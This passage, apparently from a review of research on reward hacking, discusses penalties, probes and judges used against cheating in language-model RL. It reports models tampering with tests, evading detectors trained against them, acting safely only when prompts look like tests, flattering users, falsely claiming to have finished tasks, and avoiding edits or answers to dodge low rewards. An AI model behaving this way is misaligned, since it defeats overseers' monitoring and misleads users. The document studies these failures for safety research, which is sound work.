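At λ = 10, cheating stayed close to zero, but the question probe's penalty gradually trained the model to stop answering. The table tracks ten pairs of runs on problems with correct tests.

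| Step | Code probe: honest passes | Code probe: empty answers | Question probe: honest passes | Question probe: empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24% | 26% | 19% | 41% |
| 240 | 27% | 17% | 7% | 74% |
| 360 | 22% | 21% | 2% | 90% |

The question probe rarely mistook honest solutions for cheating. In the second half of the first 120 steps, only 2.9% of the honest solutions that passed received a probe score of 0.5 or more. But the average score across all the honest solutions that passed was about 0.2, so with λ = 10 the average penalty was about 2, twice the reward for passing. The code probe's average penalty on such solutions was only 0.05. A developer using a graded penalty therefore has to check the average penalty on acceptable work as well as the number of false alarms.

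Better labels largely prevented the collapse. The researchers had trained the question probe on data that labelled many failed attempts at cheating as honest. After they corrected the labels and retrained the probe, 26.2% of attempts still passed honestly over the last 100 steps, and cheating made up 0.5% of passes. Long runs with the code probe also showed some loss of ability. With a version trained on the corrected labels, the rate of honest passes fell from 30.8% in the first 120 steps to 19.9% in the last 100.

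A detector that looked only at the words in the final files failed in a different way. At λ = 10, it limited cheating to 5.6% of passing solutions for most of the first 120 steps, but over the next 120, cheating rose to 46% of passing solutions in training. The chance that the detector would score a randomly chosen cheating solution above an honest one fell from 96% to 14%, so the penalty had begun to favour cheating. The failures were concentrated in a few runs. Another detector that used a broader set of features from the final files remained effective for all 240 steps.

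### The dispute over training against detectors

Some researchers think that better detectors and well-chosen weights can make penalties workable. Others object that penalising what a detector flags can make the detector useless as a warning. They disagree partly about what the detector is for. A penalty only has to make the unwanted behaviour less rewarding than the alternatives, while a warning has to reveal the behaviour whenever it occurs.

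The best evidence that penalties can work comes from Jiang and colleagues. With the code probe, their strong penalties kept cheating below 5% of passing solutions, and the probe remained accurate on answers from the models trained against it. In the last 120 steps of the longest runs at λ = 10, the version of the probe trained on corrected labels still scored cheating above honest work about 98% of the time. The improved judges in the medical and biography tasks also support this, since they succeeded where simple penalties had done little or nothing. Nanda, a co-author of the 2026 coding experiments, has argued that researchers should study how to use a model's internals in training.

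However, Jiang and colleagues had 133,009 labelled attempts by the same model to train their detectors on. When they trained a version of the code probe only on examples of tampering with tests, it scored other kinds of cheating above honest work just 67% of the time, where 50% is chance. Another version reached 96%, so the drop in performance depends on the design. Still, a developer who does not know which hacks to expect cannot count on results as good as theirs.

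Opponents of training against detectors can point to a run in which Wong and colleagues saw no hacking, but the general deception probe became worse at detecting it. They had set the probe to a very sensitive threshold, so it initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them wrongly. The penalty suppressed hacking, and the flags gradually disappeared. When the researchers tested the probe on a stored set of hacks, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before training. The penalty on honest answers had changed the activations that the probe relied on.

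By the end of this run, the probe had become a better basis for a penalty. It caught fewer hacks, but its false-positive rate fell by even more. These changes lower the break-even penalty from about 10.3 to about 6.3 on a problem that the model cannot solve. However, the probe had lost almost half its value as a warning, and this loss was not visible in the model's answers. The in-domain coding probe had a similar weakness. It suppressed hacking in the seven runs with a new order of problems, but the model's activations changed about as much as in the runs where the general deception probe had failed.

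A penalty can also reduce the accuracy of detectors that took no part in training. In three runs with a penalty from Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges on the same models' answers fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges or their prompts may have been too weak. Even so, the result shows that a second language model is not necessarily an independent check on the first. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a penalty on a model's written reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the hack.

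A different kind of detector may be a better safeguard. The code probe, which had played no part in the runs where the word-based detector failed, flagged 96% of the shortcuts that detector missed. In the 2026 coding experiments, activations changed mostly in the layer that the probe read and one nearby, so a probe on a distant layer might still work. But no experiment has yet shown that a detector kept out of training stays reliable through long runs on many kinds of hack.

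Wong and colleagues accept part of the objection. They advise developers to track changes in the probe's readings during training, even if the model's answers look acceptable, and they say better detection does not replace careful task design. A developer who wants to keep a detector as a warning can test it repeatedly on a fixed set of known hacks, as Wong and colleagues did in the run without visible hacking. This test shows whether the detector still recognises those hacks, but not whether it would recognise a new one.

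## Habits favoured by learned reward models: experiments and developers' reports

Reward models trained on human preferences can favour unwanted habits such as flattery, padding or stock phrases. Unlike a coding exploit, which is wrong every time it occurs, such a habit is harmless in one answer and becomes a fault when it appears in most of them. A small penalty is often enough to outweigh the reward for the habit, but it is harder to find out which habits to penalise.

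### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It gives each answer a score, and in the usual Bradley-Terry form the scores predict which answer people will choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in DPO. If opening a reply with "Okay" adds 0.1 to its score, the reward model predicts that people would choose that reply over an otherwise equal one only 52.5% of the time.

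Reinforcement training can turn this into a fixed habit. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL term, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the opening by exp(0.1 / β). If β is 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, the odds increase by a factor of about 22,000, which raises the opening from 1% of replies to 99.6%.

Judging by the same numbers, the habit should be easy to penalise. The reward gap is only 0.1, and the model can always begin a reply some other way, whereas in the coding task it often had no honest alternative. If half the replies in a group begin with "Okay" and all are otherwise equal, a penalty of 0.5 changes the advantage of those replies from +0.05 to −0.2 (without dividing by the standard deviation). Training would then discourage the habit four times as strongly as it encouraged it without the penalty.

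### Adding penalties while training runs

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look for such habits during training. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups. It sees their reward-model scores and whether each rollout scored above or below its group's average.
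2. The proposer looks for flaws in the high-scoring rollouts and describes each one so that a judge could recognise it in a single reply. It has to find the flaw in at least two groups.
3. A second check discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers. Each round adds at most one new penalty to the list.
4. A smaller model, the judge, reads every rollout and marks which penalties apply. Each of them subtracts 0.5 from the reward-model score.
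5. If no sampled rollout triggers a penalty in a given step, the method removes that penalty from the list.

Because the scores predict preferences, the weight of 0.5 can be converted into a win rate. If the judge makes no mistakes, this weight outweighs the reward for any habit that the reward model predicts will win up to 62% of otherwise equal comparisons. The method also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight doesn't cancel out of the advantages.

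Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements scored the reply. In the second, it wrote short stories, which were scored by a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. To measure quality independently of the reward models, the researchers used two benchmarks graded by another language model: MindEval, which scores counselling from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which scores stories from 0 to 100.

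| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward-model score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. With penalties, the reward-model score was lower, but the model scored higher on both benchmarks.

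GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. The researchers therefore had two other models score the same counselling conversations. Late in training, these models put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2.

A developer with a good benchmark could also have stopped the unpenalised run at its best point. Dynalize's average score late in training was still 0.15 points higher than that checkpoint's. Nearly half of that lead comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rewards natural language without repeated phrases or templates and so is close to what the penalties target. On the other four, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, the lead was between 0.03 and 0.19 points. The evidence that penalties made the writing less formulaic is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved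 the counselling. The counselling comparison is also based on one penalised run and one unpenalised run.

### Which habits fell, persisted or returned

Dynalize found 20 habits in counselling and 15 in creative writing. The counselling habits included asking several questions at once, explaining the science behind a technique without being asked, and telling patients what they had realised before the patients had said so. Some of the penalties in creative writing covered plots that grew to cosmic scale and villains who changed their minds after a short speech.

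The most common counselling habits (telling patients about their own insights, asking several questions at once and opening with filler) became much rarer but continued at low rates until the end, so their penalties stayed on the list. The proposer identified five rarer habits between steps 152 and 182, including heavy use of dashes, and these vanished within a few steps.

In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length was added to the list at step 25, later removed, and added again at step 45. The first version targeted stories of well over 2,000 words, and the second targeted stories of more than 2,500. The removal rule had dropped the penalty because no sampled story triggered it, but the reward model still favoured long stories. Keeping penalties for some time after the last detection would probably have avoided this, but would have given the judge a longer list.

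The clearest result is that the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% under the reward model alone. Under Dynalize, it rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covering such replies was added, probably the one at step 47, whose description gives "Okay, so" as an example of filler. Five other penalties on formulaic or padded replies were already in force by then and had not slowed the rise, so penalising several symptoms of formulaic writing did not teach the model to avoid it in general.

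At the end of training, over 90% of replies from the unpenalised counselling model showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. These counts come from the judge that applied the penalties, so they could omit habits that the judge had stopped recognising. The benchmark scores make it less likely that such omissions explain the whole difference.

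The experiment is also limited evidence that the proposer can discover habits unaided, because its instructions gave some of them, including padding, multiple questions, and formulaic openings and endings, as typical examples. A language model, not a clinician, classified the habits as flaws, although the reward model had learned from psychologists' judgements. Offering a patient two options or repeating back what they said may sometimes be good practice. The experiment also had no comparison run with a fixed list of penalties from the first step, which would have shown how much the continual updating contributed.

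Several penalties overlapped despite the check for duplicates. At least five of the 20 counselling penalties target unrequested explanations of why a technique works. If all five were active, a reply that triggered them all would lose 2.5 points, enough to outweigh a habit that would win 92% of comparisons according to the reward model. The later habits may have vanished quickly because earlier penalties already discouraged similar behaviour.

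### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues then tested two alternatives to penalties. The first was to train on longer conversations. A reward model given a single reply cannot detect that the previous three also began with "Okay", but it might score the repetition lower if given the whole conversation. The researchers had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and averaged the reward-model scores. Without penalties, the benchmark score rose and then fell, as before. Dynalize kept it high, and some of the 13 habits it found were the same as in the first experiment.

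The researchers also tried correcting the reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which the preferred reply scored well and triggered no penalties and the rejected reply triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test data was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original model. A policy trained on its scores still improved at first and then declined.

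Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other weaknesses after a developer corrects the known ones. They describe the habits found under the new reward model as mostly different, but about half of the 15 descriptions closely resemble earlier ones, and one has the same title, "Stacked multi-part questions". The 15,000 examples may therefore not have been enough to remove the original preferences. In either case, one round of retraining did not replace the penalties.

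### Length penalties

Length is the easiest habit to measure, because software can count words or tokens exactly. Choosing a limit is difficult. A limit of 2,000 words may suit short stories, but a hard programming task can need many times as many tokens as an easy one.

Xiaomi avoided a fixed limit when it trained its MiMo-V2.6 models by comparing each successful rollout with other successful rollouts of the same task. This penalty is separate from the one on faulty tool calls. The adjusted reward is

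reward − X × [(ℓ / ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ)]^γ

where ℓ is the rollout's length in tokens, and ℓ* is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the group's successful rollouts. The expression in square brackets cannot go below 0 or above 1. The developer chooses the largest deduction X, the tolerated excess δ, the excess s at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and the exponent γ, which controls how gradually it increases.

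For illustration, let ℓ* be 100,000 tokens, with X = 0.3, δ = 0.2, s = 1 and γ = 1. A successful rollout of up to 120,000 tokens keeps its reward of 1. One of 160,000 tokens loses 0.15, and one of 200,000 tokens or more loses 0.3. Suppose that eight rollouts in a group of sixteen succeed at an acceptable length, four succeed with the maximum deduction, and four fail. Xiaomi subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are:

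| Rollouts | Without length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, acceptable length | +0.25 | +0.325 |
| Successful, too long | +0.25 | +0.025 |
| Failed | −0.75 | −0.675 |

Training still ranks a long success above a failure, but almost stops reinforcing it. Xiaomi also exempts groups in which too few rollouts succeed, so the model can use more tokens on hard tasks.

A relative penalty can only favour the shorter successes within each group; it cannot cap their length. If every rollout of a task doubled in length, every ratio ℓ / ℓ* would stay the same, and so would the deductions.

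Xiaomi reports that the penalty improved generalisation and curbed rapid growth in length, but gives no comparison of runs with and without it. Token counts on its benchmarks still generally rose as performance improved. Xiaomi also restrained length by averaging the loss over tasks instead of tokens, and by using a grader that compared the successful solutions in a group and gave more of the advantage to the better ones. In runs on coding tasks with the smaller model, length grew rapidly without the grader and gradually with it. The evidence for an effect on length is therefore better for the grader than for the length penalty.

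### Flattery in ChatGPT

Developers' accounts of correcting a habit are weaker evidence than these experiments, because developers are reporting on their own products, usually compare one version with the next instead of running a control, and tend to change several things at once.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI, several changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). One of the changes was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

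The break-even rule describes this kind of failure well. If the new reward increases the gain from flattery and the reward that discourages flattery stays the same size, the old balance no longer holds. A developer who adds a term to the reward therefore has to recheck the existing penalties, even if they have not changed.

OpenAI first changed the released model's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It did not use a penalty to correct the released model. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not included one for sycophancy.

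According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training its next generation of models. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Of these accounts, this comes closest to a before-and-after test of a penalty, and the fall is large. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI does not say whether it used the same grader for training and testing.

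A habit can also remain common in some kinds of conversation when its average rate is low. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The company, as quoted by the blogger Willison, reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

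The same system card describes a different correction for models that claim to have finished impossible tasks. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking coding tasks that could not be completed, broken tools and requests with missing information, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do what was asked. On the coding test, 17% of its answers were deceptive, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3. When the test asked about a missing image, the rate was 9%, compared with 87%. In terms of the break-even rule, this training raises the reward for the alternative, admitting failure, instead of lowering the reward for the unwanted behaviour. It also gives the model an acceptable response to a task it cannot solve, which a penalty alone does not.

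### Goblins in OpenAI's models

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after that model's release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

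OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. This reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI describes a loop that may have helped the habit spread: rewarded answers contained the creature words, later models learned from those answers, and those models then produced the words more readily.

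To reduce creature words, OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data that contained them. It does not report using a penalty. Removing the reward has an advantage over a penalty here because it also removes the incentive for related words that nobody has listed. OpenAI's search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a penalty on goblins and gremlins would have missed, much as Dynalize's earlier penalties missed "Okay".

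The account does not show that the changes to training worked. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the personality, but this changed the prompts the model received, not the model itself. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even without the personality. OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

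### Composer and live user feedback

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on real users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two unwanted habits that this training produced.

Cursor's Composer model uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor corrected this by keeping the invalid calls in the training data as negative examples.

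In effect, the company replaced screening with a penalty. Screening had a weakness here that did not appear in the coding experiments with the replaceable test function. The invalid calls never entered an update, so training could not reinforce them directly. But training did make failed valid attempts less likely, and some of the probability they lost probably went to invalid calls. Screening is therefore risky when the alternative to the screened behaviour often earns a negative reward.

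The second habit was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits, so the model could avoid a bad score by not editing. Jackson and colleagues report that without a correction the editing rate would have fallen steeply. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, and the rate then stabilised. The model behaved like those that learned to refuse questions when wrong answers were penalised more heavily than refusals, although here a refusal to act could look like diligence.

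Neither correction has a control run. The account gives no figures for invalid calls before and after the change and does not specify how the reward for edits changed. It is better evidence that these habits can arise than that a particular penalty removes them.

### A low rate of confirmed hacks

Xiaomi gave zero reward to coding rollouts that relied on a leaked answer. It reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both models.

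The zero reward was the last of several defences. Before reinforcement training, Xiaomi added examples in which the model notices and corrects its own attempts to cheat. It removed traces of the solutions from the training environments, cut off network access to published fixes and told the model not to look for them. Another model then searched the environments for remaining loopholes, and Xiaomi repaired them until the search found no more. The hacking rate could be low mainly because the model had few opportunities to cheat. The rate also includes only the hacks that Xiaomi's checks confirmed and excludes any they missed.

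### Penalties on written reasoning

A developer could penalise signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The main objection is that the model may then hide its cheating instead of stopping, as Baker and colleagues found.

OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement training, but it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had done so by mistake for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals the models' behaviour, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept the policy because it expects that enough training pressure would eventually make the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research, a research organisation, reviewed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the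 consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with the analysis.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the company's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In these cases, the graders saw reasoning that the developers had meant to hide from them. This puts less pressure on the reasoning than a deliberate penalty for suspicious thoughts would, so the absence of clear damage at OpenAI is weak evidence that such a penalty would be safe.

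Reward can still shape a model's reasoning when graders see only its answers. In the creative-writing experiment, the reward model scored only the finished story, yet the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59% when training used no penalties. Baldo and colleagues point out that the model writes its answer as a continuation of its reasoning, so patterns that earn reward in the answer can spread to the reasoning. A penalty on answers might change the reasoning in the same way, and a developer who monitors the reasoning for cheating would need to test for that separately.

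## Whether suppression outlasts the penalty

A penalty can keep a behaviour rare while it applies, but developers keep training their models after the penalty ends, and other people fine-tune open models. The few relevant experiments suggest that suppression mostly survives unrelated training, but that the behaviour often returns when later training rewards or teaches it.

### What a low rate can hide

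A policy may learn to avoid a behaviour only under the conditions in which training penalised it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that, in the settings it studied, penalising detectable hacks left policies with a high rate of undetectable ones. The condition can also be a feature of the prompt. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment with harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. The models learned to behave safely when the style of a prompt suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested ordinary use.

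*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in remedies for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The treated models passed standard evaluations, but when a prompt resembled the original training data, they misbehaved as broadly as untreated models.

A low probability can also rise again. How fast it rises depends on whether later training rewards the behaviour or supplies examples of it. The table gives the approximate number of steps until the behaviour reaches 50% probability in the earlier two-option model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1.

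| Rate when the penalty ends | Steps if training rewards the behaviour | Steps if the model imitates examples of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 540 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 5,100 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 51 |

When training rewards the behaviour, making it ten times rarer means it takes about ten times as long to return, because the policy has to produce the behaviour before training can reinforce it. When the policy is trained to imitate examples of the behaviour, the same reduction delays its return by only about a dozen steps, because the examples supply the behaviour. Fine-tuning on such examples can therefore quickly undo a suppression that would have lasted very long under reward.

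Real relapses would be less regular than this. At a rate of 0.01%, the behaviour appears in a batch of 256 rollouts about once every 39 steps, so two runs with the same settings could relapse at quite different times.

### Four tests

Researchers can test durability in several ways, and the results mean different things.

| Test | If the behaviour stays rare | If the behaviour returns |
|---|---|---|
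| Remove the penalty and continue training on the same task | The policy earns nearly as much without the behaviour, or samples it too seldom to reinforce it | The penalty was only holding the behaviour back while the reward for it remained |
| Fine-tune on unrelated data | Ordinary changes to the parameters do not disturb the suppression | The suppression was shallow |
| Change the prompt or the task | The policy avoids the behaviour in general, at least across the settings tested | The policy learned a narrow condition |
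| Reward or demonstrate the behaviour again | The earlier training left some resistance | Little by itself, since most models can learn what training rewards |

How quickly a behaviour returns after a penalty is removed is more informative than whether it returns, but judging the speed requires a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour. One baseline is the unpenalised runs on the coding task with the replaceable test function, which went from 0.09% hacking to mostly hacking in roughly 80 to 100 steps. Suppose a penalty brought an established hack back down to 0.09% and the developer then removed the penalty. A relapse in about 90 steps would mean that the penalty had restored the original model. A relapse in 20 steps would mean that the model had kept a readiness to hack that its hack rate did not reveal, and a relapse in 500 steps would suggest a lasting resistance.

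A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that switches off a reward penalty, continues reinforcement training on the same task and measures relapse, although one may exist. Jiang and colleagues kept the penalty on throughout their longer runs, and Wu and Tang analysed a return of hacking that happened without any penalty. The available evidence comes from the other three tests and from other kinds of penalty.

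Penalties reduced hacking in two experiments that changed the setting. The penalties that Khalifa and colleagues applied to an arithmetic puzzle also reduced test exploitation on two programming benchmarks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a policy on coding tasks under a system prompt that cast it as a programmer, then tested it under four prompts. Without a penalty, the policy hacked 49.8% of the time under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade hacking. With a KL penalty during training, hacking was close to zero under all four prompts, and the policy kept most of the accuracy it gained from training. This test changed only the prompt, so it does not show how the policy would behave on a different kind of task.

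### Removing a KL penalty

The experiment closest to lifting a penalty used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), a research update on the forum LessWrong, describes the experiment, which aimed to make a model give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of such advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

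The researchers diluted the bad medical advice with good advice from other fields, but this did not separate giving bad medical advice from general misalignment. General misalignment still appeared when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. It disappeared completely only when they reduced the bad advice to a twelfth, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty did separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. For each medical example, the researchers had GPT-4o write a parallel one in another field, such as finance. During fine-tuning, they penalised the new model for differing from the original on these parallel examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

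When they then removed the KL penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice, the model became generally misaligned again. This happened with both adapters (small sets of added weights) and a steering vector (a single direction added to the model's activations). The post doesn't report the misalignment rate after the reversion or the number of training steps, so we can't tell how quickly or completely the suppression failed.

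The researchers explain the reversion by comparing the two solutions. The generally misaligned model fitted the medical examples better, and with smaller changes to its parameters. It also lost less accuracy on them when the researchers added noise to those parameters. Once the penalty was gone, these advantages favoured a return to the generally misaligned solution.

Some of the narrow models had learned the general tendency towards misalignment too weakly for it to show. With a weaker KL penalty, a model could give no misaligned answers at first, but misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to its parameters. Models trained with a stronger penalty passed this test, but these were the models that reverted when training continued, so the test did not predict whether the suppression would last.

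Suppression by a reward penalty might last longer than this or less long. A hack would earn its full reward directly as soon as the penalty ended, whereas the general misalignment here was never in the training examples and came back as a side effect of learning something else. But a rare hack would return more slowly under reward than under imitation.

Another penalty in the loss held up better against this kind of indirect training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied pairs of behaviours in which fine-tuning a model to show one also brings out the other. The researchers first applied negative preference optimisation, the unlearning method with a built-in stopping point, to the second behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on the first, and the second appeared in 0% of answers. To use this method, a developer must know in advance which second behaviour to expect. The later fine-tuning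 also did not teach that behaviour directly, which would have been a harder test.

### Teaching a suppressed behaviour again

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, combined a reward penalty with later fine-tuning. They first taught a model to cheat by training it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor had chosen it. They measured cheating as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the cued wrong answer when the cue was present. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3%.

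To suppress the cheating, they ran 60 steps of GRPO with a reward of +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted one. They compared this with training the model to imitate honest answers and with a new method, PEARL. PEARL starts some rollouts partway through a stored cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering. It builds on a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that gets past those tokens may continue as if it had never had the training.

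He and colleagues then fine-tuned the suppressed models, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or on new examples of the cheating. The table gives the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B.

| Suppression method | Before further training | After unrelated data | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
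| GRPO with penalty | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Training on unrelated data nearly doubled the post-GRPO rate, but left it at less than half of the original model's 26.1%. Training on the 2,000 cheating examples undid almost half of the reduction. The suppression from the penalty was no more durable here than that from plain imitation, although the two methods work quite differently.

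On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone left the cheating rate unchanged at 74.8%, while accuracy on questions without a cue fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. He and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variation among the rollouts, which also stops a penalty from acting on any dominant behaviour. A short round of imitation training before GRPO brought cheating down to 1.3%. When they fine-tuned the model trained with GRPO alone on the unrelated reasoning data, its cheating rate dropped to 5.2%. Unrelated training can evidently erase an unwanted habit as well as revive one, so a test of whether suppression survives further training needs an untreated model for comparison.

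The second experiment includes such a comparison. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, then suppressed the misalignment with general safety data. GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of imitation, and the GRPO reward was a judge's score for how well aligned each answer was. Afterwards they trained the suppressed models on insecure code again, and did the same training on the original model, which had never been misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

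| Starting model | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by imitation | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

All three suppressed models resisted the insecure code better than the original did. If suppression had only hidden an intact tendency, the suppressed models should have relapsed faster than the original model learned the behaviour. The safety data may explain part of the resistance, since the original model did not receive it.

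The size of GRPO's advantage over imitation is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded these results. When Qwen3-30B graded the answers instead, after 18,000 examples, 13.3% were misaligned after GRPO and 17.1% after imitation. PEARL's rate stayed below 2% with every judge. PEARL uses up to three times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO, but its rate was still lower when He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number (0.1% compared with 1.5% after 18,000 examples, in a version without the round of imitation).

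Neither experiment fully tests a penalty on a rewarded behaviour. The models had learned to misbehave by imitation, so the penalty had no competing reward to overcome. The relapse tests also used imitation instead of reward.

### Discouraged first, rewarded later

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when reinforcement training rewards a behaviour that earlier training discouraged. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The model learned from invented documents describing the rules, then imitated answers that followed them, and finally went through 60 steps of GRPO in which a judge scored each answer against the constitution. This last stage resembles a penalty because answers that break a rule score lower.

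They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same kind of request in plain form. The table shows the share of new requests, also rewritten as mathematics problems, to which the model gave a seriously harmful answer.

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS-20B | 82% | About the same as the constitution-trained models |
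| Trained on the constitution | 60% | About the same as the original |
| Trained on the constitution, which continued to earn reward on some prompts | Lower than without that reward | 65% |

The original model had started at 8%, and the constitution-trained models even lower. The earlier training therefore delayed the behaviour by some tens of steps but did not prevent it. Khursheed and colleagues also trained a model on a constitution without the rule against harm, and it learned the behaviour about as slowly as the others, so the delay was apparently a general effect of the extra training rather than resistance to this behaviour in particular. Reminding the models of their constitution after the harmful training did not restore their refusals.

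This experiment also shows how narrow a condition can be. The original model learned to answer most of the mathematical versions, but its rate of harmful answers to plain requests barely rose. An evaluation that used only plain requests would have missed nearly all of the change.

The constitution still affected the models' reasoning, although it no longer controlled their behaviour. Reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a blade was "just a small weapon", preceded 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's.

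In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models in coding environments they could exploit. The original model's hack rate on one set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models also learned to hack. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution did not reduce the hacking. On another set of coding tasks, the constitution-trained models had hacked about as often as the original before this training, so there was little suppression on those tasks that could have persisted.

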